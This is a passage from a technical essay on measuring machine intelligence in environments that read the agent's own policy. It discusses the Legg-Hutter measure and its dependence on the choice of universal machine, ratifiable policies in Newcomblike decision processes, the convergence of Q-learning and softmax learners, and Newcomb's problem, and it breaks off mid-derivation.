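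The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with intricate observations that always gives the maximum reward is complex, but every agent does perfectly in it. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they want to favor agents that use Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but gets the player shot in round 13. They still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer in that round, though a player who missed the pattern might survive by luck. Under their weights, environments where a simple pattern continues count for more than those where it breaks in round 13, so a player who follows the pattern scores higher on average.

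*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, there is little reason to prefer these weights to others.

No program can calculate the score exactly, because $K$ is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only asymptotically computable and develops an approximation. Alexander and colleagues expect the same technique to work for their extended version of the score.

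We can also treat the sum as the agent's value in a single environment. If we draw an environment at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and leave the agent in it, the agent's expected total reward is its score divided by the sum of the weights. Since the agent sees only percepts, the random draw and the environment it selects together act as one random environment. In their work on mixtures of agents, Alexander and colleagues prove that any weighted average of this kind that meets some weak technical conditions equals, up to a constant factor, the agent's value in a single environment. *AIXI*, Hutter's theoretical best agent, is by definition an optimal policy for such a mixture of environments.

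### The same sum over extended environments

The formula requires only a weight for each environment and a value for each agent in it, so $\mu$ can depend on the agent's hypothetical behaviour. Alexander and colleagues take the sum over all well-behaved computable extended environments and call the result $\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi)$, the agent's *universal self-reflection intelligence*. They define it only for computable agents, because a computable extended environment receives the agent as a program.

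They call an agent self-reflective if it bases its actions partly on its own hypothetical behaviour. They argue that an agent needs this ability to do well on average, because rewards that depend on its hypothetical actions would otherwise often seem random. They compare this to a game whose rules depend on the contents of a box. Players may freely look inside, and those who do have an advantage. The agent takes the place of the box in an extended environment.

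The extended score also rewards agents for learning well in ordinary environments, so it doesn't separate that ability from an agent's grasp of its own behaviour. The sum includes every deterministic ordinary environment, and a program needs few bits to ignore an input. If two agents understand their own behaviour equally well, the better learner in ordinary environments can therefore get the higher $\Upsilon_{ext}$.

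### Telling equivalent agents apart

Traditionally equivalent agents have the same value in every ordinary deterministic environment. They also have the same value in random environments, because the agent's factor for each history is the same for both, either 0 or 1. Every term in the sum $\Upsilon$ is therefore equal, so both agents have the same $\Upsilon$.

$\Upsilon_{ext}$ can differ between traditionally equivalent agents such as $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. As we saw, one extended environment gives $\pi_1$ a value of 1 and $\pi_2$ a value of 0. Differences in other environments could cancel this difference, so Alexander and colleagues choose a machine that gives this environment almost all the weight.

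A less extreme machine is enough. Suppose the one-bit program 0 computes this environment, and every other program consists of 111 followed by a program for some standard machine. This environment has weight ½, and all the others have a total weight of at most ⅛. Values lie between −1 and 1, so the two agents' values differ by at most 2 in any environment. The other environments can therefore change the gap between the scores by at most ¼, so $\pi_1$ scores at least ¼ more than $\pi_2$.

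The proof shows that some machine gives different scores to some pair of equivalent agents. Alexander and colleagues call this machine unreasonable, but they suggest that on a reasonable one, an agent would need to reflect on its behaviour in impossible situations to score well. The proof doesn't support this suggestion, because it relies on a machine built to make the scores differ.

### Does a high score require self-reflection?

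The score depends only on the function $\pi$, while self-reflection, as Alexander and colleagues define it, concerns how an agent chooses. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar gap in their measure. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a table, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments.

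A table can also do well on the extended score, at least with discounting. Finitely many environments carry nearly all the weight, and finitely many early turns carry nearly all the discounted reward. When a computable agent interacts with these environments, each percept in those turns depends on only finitely many of the agent's answers. If the agent has a high score, a table that lists these answers and returns one fixed action everywhere else gets almost the same score, though it does no reasoning about itself.

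Legg and Hutter can accept such a table because they define intelligence as performance. To accept it, Alexander and colleagues would have to define self-reflection as performance too, which would make the claim that a high score requires self-reflection true by definition.

They might answer that nobody could write the table without first studying the agent's hypothetical behaviour. Perhaps, but then the designer did the reflecting. The more interesting case is an ordinary learner with no such table, which has to discover the rules from its rewards. The box analogy is misleading here because the player can't change what is in the box, whereas an agent's designer can change the agent's hypothetical behaviour. On impossible histories, the reality check makes that behaviour so simple that nobody needs to study it.

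A simpler trick is to use an agent that always plays A. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) shows how to keep such agents from getting a high ordinary score. On a suitable machine, each environment has the same complexity as the one with the signs of all rewards reversed. An agent that ignores rewards acts the same in both, so its values cancel and its score is 0. The values would also cancel in extended environments if the machine gave each one the same complexity as its reversed version. This doesn't affect a learner with a reality check, which responds to rewards on every history it actually encounters.

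I think a weaker version of the claim holds, namely that knowing its own hypothetical behaviour would help an agent in many extended environments, but a high score does not prove that the agent has this knowledge.

### Dependence on the machine

Suppose the three environments in the table have lengths of 4, 2 and 5 bits on a second machine. The agent that always plays A now scores 0.0625 and the alternating agent scores 0.28125, which reverses their order.

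By a well-known theorem, if machine A can simulate machine B using a program of $c$ bits, switching from B to A adds at most $c$ bits to the shortest program for any environment, so each weight falls by at most a factor of $2^c$. That factor is about 1,000 for only 10 bits, and a much smaller one can reverse a ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple.

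*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can change when the choice of universal machine is unrestricted. The paper uses discounted rewards between 0 and 1, so scores also lie between 0 and 1. For example, an environment can give a reward of 1 forever after one particular first action and 0 forever after any other. Some universal machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. On that machine, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. If AIXI's first action leads to 0, AIXI scores almost 0 there, even though it has the highest possible score on the machine that defines it.

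Leike and Hutter also show that any computable policy $\pi$, including one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the highest score. They add one environment to a standard mixture of environments. The added environment sends the same percepts as the mixture while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from $\pi$. They give this environment weight ½ and the original mixture weight $\varepsilon/2$.

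While the agent follows $\pi$, the added environment and the mixture predict the same percepts, so their relative weights stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. Departing from $\pi$ yields reward only if the original mixture is right, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore does best to keep following $\pi$ as long as the value of doing so under the mixture exceeds $\varepsilon$. An AIXI built on these weights could predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly for its whole lifetime, which is worse than random guessing.

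The choice of machine does much less harm when a system only predicts a sequence and doesn't act on it. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so the evidence eventually corrects its initial weights, and a change of machine adds only a bounded number of errors. An agent sees only what follows the actions it takes, so if its initial weights make an action look disastrous, it never tries that action and never learns whether the weights were wrong.

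Requiring that a machine and a standard machine can simulate each other with short programs doesn't exclude the bad machines. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bad machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. For the standard machine to simulate the bad one, its program must include a program for $\pi$, which is tiny if $\pi$ does nothing. Leike and Hutter also point out that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to find natural machines through the probabilities that machines simulate one another, which failed because the stable distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

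The symmetry that Alexander and Hutter propose excludes some bad machines. An agent that always takes the rewarded first action ignores rewards, so it couldn't score near the maximum on a symmetric machine. But many machines are symmetric, so the condition isn't enough to determine which one to use.

### Whether the reality check raises the score

The same dependence leaves open whether $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$, the agent $\pi$ with a reality check, scores higher than $\pi$. Alexander and colleagues divide the well-behaved extended environments into those where $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$ does better, those where $\pi$ does better, and those where they do equally well. Adding the reality check changes the score by the weighted total of the gains in the first group minus the weighted total of the losses in the second.

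Their published discussion says that $\pi_{\mathrm{RC}}$ would probably score lower if the heavily weighted environments belonged mostly to the third group, but they must mean the second, because the third group contributes nothing to the change. The third group includes all ordinary environments, so on a machine that gives those most of the weight, the two scores are close together and either could be higher.

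Alexander and colleagues find it plausible that the reality check would help on a natural machine, at least for intelligent agents that aren't already self-reflective. They think so because they consider environments that punish freezing to be contrived. Program length doesn't obviously support this, because an environment that punishes freezing and one that rewards it can have programs that differ by little more than a sign. If both have about the same weight, they roughly cancel.

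Freezing could still favour the reality check, because it makes both the environment with zeroed rewards and its opposite easier to learn. The earlier test results mostly fit this, but they cover only 25 hand-written environments and their opposites, so they can't show how a sum over infinitely many would turn out.

### Opponents made from the agent itself

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe pointed out in 2010 that weighting by program length also makes social intelligence hard to measure. An environment with an intelligent opponent needs a long program. If the opponent adds 1,000 bits, the weight falls by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. Tests that generate environments at random have the same problem because they almost never produce such an opponent.

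*Extended subdomains* (Alexander, 2022) proposes that the environment use a copy of the tested agent as the opponent. Suppose a program $F$ takes any agent $a$ and builds a game $F(a)$ against $a$. Each such game is about as complex as $F$ and $a$ together. An extended environment $F^*$ can run $F$ on whichever agent is taking the test. Alexander proves that an agent $a$ performs in $F^*$ exactly as it does in $F(a)$, provided that performance doesn't depend on how the programs are written. $F^*$ is only about as complex as $F$, because it contains no opponent of its own.

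His example, a program of 10 to 20 lines, is a game of paper-rock-scissors in which the copy trains twice on every move. The extra training is also part of his answer to the objection that playing against oneself isn't social. An agent's behaviour depends on its training, so a copy with a different history can behave quite differently. He imagines playing chess against a copy that has had 50 years of random experience. He also argues that a built-in opponent would favour agents of a similar design, which would be as arbitrary as judging a Martian by how well it raises a human baby.

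This makes intelligent opponents easy to include, but each agent meets only copies of itself, so improving an agent also improves its opponent. In the paper-rock-scissors example, an agent that always plays rock draws every round, because its copy also plays rock however much it trains. A capable learner may lose to a copy that learns faster, and would then score lower than the agent that always plays rock. Alexander calls his solution partial. He suggests that a sum restricted to social extended environments could measure social intelligence, but he doesn't know how to identify those environments.

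## Optimal and stable policies when the environment reads the policy

In an ordinary environment with discounted rewards, we can work out an optimal policy one history at a time. At each history we compare the actions by their immediate reward plus the best that can follow, and pick the highest. The *Bellman optimality equation* expresses this rule. If $V^*(h)$ is the highest expected discounted reward obtainable after a history $h$ that ends in a percept, then

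$$V^*(h)=\max_{y}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma V^*(hyx)\bigr],$$

where $x$ is the percept that follows action $y$, $r$ is its reward and $\gamma<1$ is the discount factor.

The rule works because the probability of a history is the product of the agent's factor and the environment's factor. A new choice at $h$ changes only the agent's factor, and only for histories that continue $h$. In an extended environment, the environment's factor also depends on $\pi$, so a new choice at $h$ can change the rewards at histories that do not continue $h$.

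### Why choosing history by history fails

Suppose the agent first observes L or R with equal probability, and only its first action matters. The reward is 1 if the agent would play B after either observation, ½ if it would play A after either, and 0 if it would play different actions after L and R.

An agent that plays A after both L and R gets a reward of ½. Changing its answer after only one of them lowers the reward to 0, so no change at a single history helps, even though playing B after both gives twice the reward. This can't happen in an ordinary environment with discounting, where a policy is optimal if no change at a single history would raise the expected reward from that history onward.

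The failure in the tempting button example is different. A single change would help, but the gain comes on turns without a button, so a comparison made at the button leaves it out. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) calculates the expected payoffs for a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. An agent that picks the better action after seeing the boxes expects \$11,000, while one that commits beforehand to taking only the full box expects \$990,010. To get the larger sum without a commitment device, the agent has to choose a rule for all observations at once and evaluate it as if it had not yet seen the boxes.

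### When randomising is strictly best

In an ordinary environment, if an agent tosses a coin at the start and then follows $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$, its value is the average of the two policies' values. Value is linear in such mixtures, so a mixture never has a higher value than the best policy in it.

For a single choice in an extended environment, the value is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a,\pi),$$

where $r(a,\pi)$ is the expected reward for $a$ when the environment responds to $\pi$. Now $\pi$ appears twice. Let there be two actions, let each action $a$ pay $1-\pi(a)$, and let $p$ be the probability of one of them. Then

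$$V=p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p).$$

This is 0 at $p=0$ and $p=1$ and reaches its maximum of ½ at $p=½$, so the best policy is an equal mixture of two policies that each have value 0.

Decision theorists know this payoff rule from a story called Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the traveller will be. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which escaping gives a reward of 10 and Death picks each city with the same probability as the traveller. The traveller does best by choosing each city with probability 1/2, which gives an expected reward of 5.

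If each action pays $\pi(a)$ instead of $1-\pi(a)$, the value is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, and an equal mixture is the worst policy.

### Whether the environment also sees the coin

The traveller's mixed policy works only because Death knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If Death also knows the outcome, he is always in the city the traveller chooses, and every policy has value 0.

If the environment sees the random number the agent uses to choose its action, value is linear in the agent's action probabilities again. Suppose the agent draws a random number $u$ and plays A when $u<p$. For each value of $u$, an environment that knows $u$ faces a deterministic agent. The random agent's value is therefore an average of the values of deterministic agents, so randomising can't beat the best of them.

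Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study both kinds of access in games where one player can pay to simulate the other's robot. In their example, the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with probability ⅓ each. An opponent who learns only these probabilities gains nothing, but one who learns the sampled move wins every round.

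Which case applies depends on where the random numbers come from. In the formal definition, a random agent returns probabilities, so an extended environment that receives $\pi$ gets the probabilities but not the outcome of the random draw. But a program that computes its "random" numbers from its own history is a deterministic agent, so anyone who can run it on that history can compute the same numbers.

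### Environments with no best policy

An environment's response can also change abruptly as $\pi$ changes, and then there may be no optimal policy. In Kovařík and colleagues' central example, Bob's robot asks Alice for a loan of \$100,000. If she lends and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain \$20,000. If it defects, Bob gains \$100,000 and Alice loses the same amount. If she refuses, both get nothing.

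Suppose Alice learns the robot's probability $c$ of cooperating before she decides. In thousands of dollars, lending gives her an expected $20c-100(1-c)=120c-100$, which is positive when $c$ exceeds ⅚. If she lends, Bob expects $100-80c$, so he wants the lowest $c$ that still gets him the loan. Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice breaks ties in Bob's favour. She then lends at exactly ⅚, and Bob's optimum is $c=⅚$, which gives him an expected \$33,300 or so. If she instead refuses at exactly ⅚, Bob has no optimum, because for any $c$ above ⅚ he could earn more by choosing a slightly lower $c$ that is still above ⅚.

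Such a jump requires exact knowledge of $c$. If Alice ran the robot several times and decided from the results, her chance of lending would change smoothly with $c$. With finitely many states and actions, the policies form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function on such a set reaches its maximum. Bell and colleagues therefore focus on environments that depend continuously on the policy. They consider this realistic because an environment that can't extract exact probabilities from an agent's code can still estimate them by sampling.

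### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* (NDP) as a Markov decision process in which the probabilities of the next state $T(s,a,\pi)$ and the bounded reward $R(s,a,s',\pi)$ may depend on the policy $\pi$ as well as on the state and action. It has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor $\gamma<1$. "Policy" is used here in the narrow sense, where the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of action $a$ depends only on the current state $s$. With only one state the process is a *bandit* problem, for which Bell and colleagues usually set $\gamma=0$, so that only the immediate reward counts.

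Their motivating example is traffic. If a driverless car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which, careful days may well go better than aggressive ones. Once drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they start to cut these cars off, and the earlier comparison no longer predicts how a careful policy will do. The drivers need not respond rationally, which is one reason Bell and colleagues don't simply treat such problems as games.

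A learner changes its policy over time, and an NDP responds to its current policy. An extended environment could do the same by taking the actual history, replacing the latest observation with each possible state in turn, and querying the agent on each resulting history. The tempting button queries the agent in a similar way.

If we hold $\pi$ fixed inside $T$ and $R$, we get an ordinary MDP, $N_\pi$. It plays the same role as $\mu_\pi$ did for extended environments.

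### Ratifiable policies

Let $q_\pi(a\mid s)$ be the expected discounted reward for taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, while the environment responds to $\pi$ throughout. A policy $\pi$ is *strongly ratifiable* if, in every state, each action it takes with positive probability has the highest $q_\pi$, so $\pi$ is optimal for the MDP it brings about. The term comes from philosophers who hold that a decision is rational only if the chosen act still looks best supposing one has decided on it.

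Ratifiable and optimal policies can be the same or very different. Bell and colleagues discuss the four problems below, and the values follow from the payoffs in each problem.

| Problem | Optimal policy | Value | Strongly ratifiable policies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Each city with probability ½ | 5 | The same | 5 |
| Coordination with a copy | Always $a$ | 2 | Always $a$ | 2 |
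| | | | Always $b$ | 1 |
| | | | $a$ with probability ⅓ | ⅔ |
| Penalty for imbalance | $a$ with probability 0.505 | 0.5025 | Always $a$ | −24 |
| Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors | Any single move, always | 0 | Each move with probability ⅓ | −3 |

In the coordination problem, the agent plays against an opponent with the same policy. Each gets 2 if both play $a$, 1 if both play $b$, and 0 otherwise. In the third problem, action $b$ gives a reward of $-100(p-½)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of $a$, and action $a$ always gives 1 more. Since $a$ is better under every policy, only "always $a$" is ratifiable, but it incurs a penalty of 25.

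In the last problem, the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and the opponent again has the agent's own probabilities. Wins and losses are then equally likely, so the average reward in rounds that aren't draws is −4.5. Always playing rock guarantees a draw, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move with equal probability. This is also the worst policy, because it produces the fewest draws.

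The same problem arises for the robot in the trust game. Whenever Alice lends, defecting earns Bob 100 and cooperating earns him 20, so no policy that gets the loan is ratifiable. Every policy that leads her to refuse the loan is ratifiable, because both actions then earn him 0.

Bell and colleagues prove that every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. The proof is short when there is one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. Let $d(p)$ be the expected reward for $a$ minus that for $b$ when the policy plays $a$ with probability $p$.

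- If $d(0)\leq 0$, always playing $b$ is ratifiable.
- If $d(1)\geq 0$, always playing $a$ is ratifiable.
- Otherwise $d$ starts positive and ends negative, so by continuity it is 0 somewhere in between. At that $p$ both actions are equally good and the mixture is ratifiable.

The proof for the general case assigns to each policy $\pi$ the set of policies that are optimal in $N_\pi$. This set is never empty, because every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy, and it contains every mixture of its members. Continuity ensures that if a sequence of policies converges to $\pi$, and policies optimal in the corresponding MDPs also converge, their limit is optimal in $N_\pi$. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set, which makes it strongly ratifiable.

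The result can fail without continuity. Suppose Death goes to Damascus if the traveller stays there with probability at least ½, and otherwise to Aleppo. Given where Death goes, a traveller who stays with probability at least ½ would do better by always fleeing, and one who stays with a lower probability would do better by always staying. No policy is therefore ratifiable, though staying with probability exactly ½ is still optimal, with a value of 5.

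### Where a learner can settle

The convergence theorems concern *value-based* learners, which have no model of the environment and rely on estimates $Q(s,a)$ of future reward, as Q-learning does. When action $a$ in state $s$ leads to reward $r$ and state $s'$, the Q-learning update is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl(r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Two related methods, SARSA and Expected SARSA, estimate the value of $s'$ slightly differently.

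The learner also needs a way to choose actions from its estimates. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise explores. A *softmax* learner takes each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$. At a high temperature $\beta$ it chooses almost uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ falls it concentrates on the actions with the highest estimates. In the theory, $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ both shrink to 0 over time.

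Bell and colleagues' main theorem makes two assumptions about the learner. First, it is greedy in the limit, meaning that its chance of taking an action that looks clearly worse than the best goes to 0. Second, if its policy converges to some $\pi_\infty$, its estimates converge to the true values $q_{\pi_\infty}$. Under these assumptions, any such $\pi_\infty$ is strongly ratifiable on the states that the learner visits infinitely often.

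To prove this, suppose the policy converges to $\pi_\infty$, and some action is worse than the best one by $\delta$ under $q_{\pi_\infty}$. The estimates become accurate, so from some point on this action's estimated value is at least $\delta/2$ below that of the best action. A learner that is greedy in the limit takes it with probability approaching 0, so $\pi_\infty$ gives it probability 0.

The assumption about accurate estimates is mild. It holds for all three update rules in a continuous NDP if the learner keeps its estimates in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and uses suitable learning rates, such as $1/n$ at the $n$-th visit. Once the policy has almost stopped changing, the rewards and transitions have too, so the learner in effect faces a fixed MDP.

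If the learner stops exploring, its estimates need to be accurate only for actions it keeps taking. The theorem then guarantees only *weak* ratifiability, meaning that all actions with positive probability in a state have equal $q_\pi$. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, so a learner can get stuck on one for lack of evidence about the alternatives. The optimal policy may not be even weakly ratifiable. In the problem with the penalty for imbalance, for example, the best policy takes both actions although $a$ always gives 1 more reward. A learner that explores forever can converge only to "always $a$", which has value −24.

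### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy always exists in a continuous NDP, but learners don't always find one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An ε-greedy learner always gives one city a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, so it can't reach this policy and never converges.

A softmax learner can represent the even mixture and may still fail to reach one. Bell and colleagues construct a bandit with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which the expected reward for $a_i$ is

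$$\pi(a_{i+1})+4\cdot 13^3\,\pi(a_i)\prod_{j}\bigl(\pi(a_j)-¼\bigr),$$

with $a_1$ following $a_3$. The second term applies only when all three probabilities are at least ¼. The even mixture is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It is also optimal, because both terms contribute most to the value there.

Near the even mixture, however, an action earns more when the policy favours it. With probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the three actions have expected rewards of about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01. The learner therefore raises its estimate for the action it already prefers and moves away from the even mixture, which is its best policy.

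Under the theorem's assumptions, the policy almost surely does not converge. The learner must explore infinitely often and use the same learning rate for all actions. Smaller and smaller differences between its estimates must produce comparatively large differences in probability, as they do when a softmax learner's temperature falls to 0. The rewards must also be random enough that two estimates are never exactly equal. By the previous theorem, the even mixture is the only possible limit, and the policy can converge to it only if the differences between the estimates shrink to 0. But close to the mixture these differences grow on average, and the noise in the rewards keeps moving them away from 0.

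Game theory has a similar process called *fictitious play*, in which each player responds to the record of the others' past moves. It doesn't always converge, but when it does, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The resemblance is close because, in a symmetric game, a policy is ratifiable against a copy of itself exactly when the policy and its copy form a Nash equilibrium.

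Bell and colleagues also tested softmax learners on an asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which a traveller whom Death meets in Aleppo still gets 5. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability ⅔, which is also optimal and worth about 6.67. The learners had a temperature of $n^{-\alpha}$ at step $n$. A run counted as successful if the learner's estimate of Aleppo's value was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps, since a learner stuck on Aleppo would have an estimate near 5. Over at least 20,000 runs for each $\alpha$, the learners converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough.

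In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, five softmax runs did not settle, and in five ε-greedy runs with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the learner cycled through the moves more and more slowly. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that neither kind of learner can converge here. The ε-greedy learner does better by not converging. While it stays with one move for a long time, it draws nearly every round and loses about 0.09 per round because of exploration, whereas it would lose 3 per round at the only policy where it could settle.

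### What the frequencies can be

A learner whose policy never settles may still take each action a stable share of the time. Bell and colleagues derive three conditions on these long-run frequencies for bandits and for learners, such as ε-greedy ones, that almost always take the action with the highest estimate. Write $r_a(b)$ for the expected reward for $b$ when the policy always plays $a$. If the frequencies converge, then:

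- $r_a(a)$ is the same number $U$ for every action $a$ that keeps a positive frequency. Almost all plays of $a$ happen while the policy is close to "always $a$", so the estimate for $a$ approaches $r_a(a)$, and an action with a lower estimate would drop out.
- If several actions keep a positive frequency, then for each such $a$ some other action $b$ has $r_a(b)\geq r_a(a)$. Otherwise the learner could at some point play $a$ forever.
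- If the learner keeps exploring an action $b$ whose frequency goes to 0, then $r_b(b)<U$, or $r_a(b)\leq U$ for some $a$ that keeps a positive frequency. If neither held, the estimate for $b$ would end up above $U$. This condition assumes that nearly all the exploring happens while the policy is close to one of the frequent actions.

In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo yields a reward of 5 and always staying yields 0, so by the first condition only one city can keep a positive frequency. It can't be Damascus, since Aleppo yields 10 to someone who usually stays and 5 to someone who always flees, both more than 0. If an ε-greedy learner's frequencies converge, it therefore goes to Aleppo almost all the time and averages about 5, although it could get 6.67. It never stops returning briefly to Damascus, because an occasional visit there yields 10, which makes Damascus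 look better until the learner stays and Death follows.

### Newcomb's problem with numbers

In the original Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds \$1,000 and an opaque box holds \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent takes the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Let $p$ be the agent's probability of one-boxing, and suppose the predictor reads $p$ and fills the opaque box with probability $p$, without seeing the draw. One-boxing then pays $1{,}000{,}000p$ on average and two-boxing pays 1,000 more, so the value is

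$$V(p)=p\cdot 1{,}000{,}000p+(1-p)(1{,}000{,}000p+1{,}000)=1{,}000{,}000p+1{,}000(1-p).$$

| $p$ | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$0 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
| 0.5 | \$500,000 | \$501,000 | \$500,500 |
| 0.9 | \$900,000 | \$901,000 | \$900,100 |
| 1 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000,000 |

The optimal policy is always to one-box. But for any fixed policy that the environment reads, two-boxing pays \$1,000 more than one-boxing, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to two-box, which is worth \$1,000. The optimal policy also fails the Bellman equation, because its value is \$1,000,000 but two-boxing would pay \$1,001,000 when the environment reads that policy.

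A value-based learner compares entries within a row. If its policy stays near $p=0.9$ for long enough, its estimates approach \$900,000 for one-boxing and \$901,000 for two-boxing, and it shifts towards two-boxing. Each percentage-point drop in $p$ reduces its expected payoff by \$9,990. But the drop lowers the payoffs of both actions equally, so the comparison favours two-boxing at every $p$ down to 0.

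The theorem rules out convergence to one-boxing for a learner that keeps exploring, but the conditions on frequencies allow an ε-greedy learner to one-box almost all the time. While it one-boxes, each exploratory two-boxing pays about \$1,000 extra and slowly raises the learner's estimate of two-boxing's value. When that estimate exceeds the one for one-boxing, the learner switches, finds the opaque box empty and soon switches back. It takes roughly 1,000 profitable explorations to offset one such switch to two-boxing, so these switches can become very rare. A learner that starts out two-boxing may keep two-boxing permanently, because one-boxing then almost always pays nothing.

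If the predictor also sees the coin, one-boxing always pays \$1,000,000 and two-boxing always pays \$1,000, so the problem is an ordinary one that a standard learner can solve without difficulty. The agents in Alexander and colleagues' library that learned to one-box had rewards of this kind. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), unmodified reinforcement learning also reached the solution with maximum expected utility in Newcomb's problem. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem if the prediction in the 2016 paper tracked the agent's action rather than its probability.

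One-boxing can be optimal even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor has accuracy $\alpha$ and fills the opaque box with probability $(2\alpha-1)p+(1-\alpha)$, the value rises with $p$ when $\alpha$ is above 0.5005. With prizes of 10 and 1, the threshold is 0.55. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which an agent that knew the predictor's rule and searched over policies one-boxed above this threshold.

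### The causal and evidential readings

Wolpert and Benford (2010) quote Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, yet people split almost evenly over which choice it is. One can get either answer from the table, depending on whether one compares entries within a row or the values of different rows.

Causal decision theorists compare actions within a row. In MacDermott and colleagues' formalisation, the theory evaluates an action by setting it from outside and leaving the prediction unchanged. The predictor has already read $p$ and left, so whatever $p$ was, taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more. Comparing actions by $q_\pi$ is the same comparison. As with the transparent boxes, a causal theorist can accept that one-boxers leave richer and still defend comparing actions this way.

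Evidential decision theorists ask what the action would indicate about the boxes. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues for one-boxing on the grounds that, with a nearly infallible predictor, one's credence in getting the million given that one takes only the opaque box is very high. When the predictor reads $p$ without seeing the draw, the argument depends on what the agent knows about its own $p$. If the agent considers all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, one-boxing is evidence that $p$ is high. The chance that the opaque box is full is then ⅔ given one-boxing and ⅓ given two-boxing, so one-boxing has an expected payoff of about \$666,667 against \$334,333. If the agent already knows its $p$, the action tells it nothing more about the box, and the evidential comparison also favours two-boxing by \$1,000.

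*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that learns by repeating what has worked well ends up following evidential decision theory. Bell and colleagues explain that their learners behave differently because they choose a policy but assign values to single actions, and so never compare one row with another. In most earlier work on learning in such problems, the learner assigns a value to whatever it chooses, such as a whole policy.

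A causal theory can also support one-boxing when the choice is between policies. MacDermott and colleagues describe one in which the intervention sets the agent's decision rule instead of its action. The prediction is an effect of the rule, so this theory recommends one-boxing. A designer who fixes $p$ before the predictor reads it is in the same position and should set $p=1$ on either the causal or the evidential theory. The philosophical dispute is about an agent that acts after the reading. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle that dispute, because it describes where certain learners can converge, and decision theorists still disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable.

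## Planning and learning methods that allow for the dependence

Value-based learners compare actions while treating the environment's response as fixed, whereas policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and the learner repeatedly moves them along the *gradient* of the policy's value, which is the direction that raises the value fastest. When the environment responds to the policy, this gradient has two terms, and the standard algorithms estimate only one.

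### What the usual gradient leaves out

Let $J(\theta,\varphi)$ be the value of the policy with parameters $\theta$ when the environment responds to the policy with parameters $\varphi$. An agent with parameters $\theta$ gets $V(\theta)=J(\theta,\theta)$, so by the chain rule

$$\nabla V(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\varphi)\big|_{\varphi=\theta}}_{\text{choice term}}+\underbrace{\nabla_\varphi J(\theta,\varphi)\big|_{\varphi=\theta}}_{\text{response term}}.$$

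The choice term is the effect of choosing differently while the environment stays as it is. The response term is the effect of the environment's reaction to the new policy.

In Newcomb's problem, let $p$ be the agent's probability of one-boxing and $q$ the probability that the predictor has read. Then

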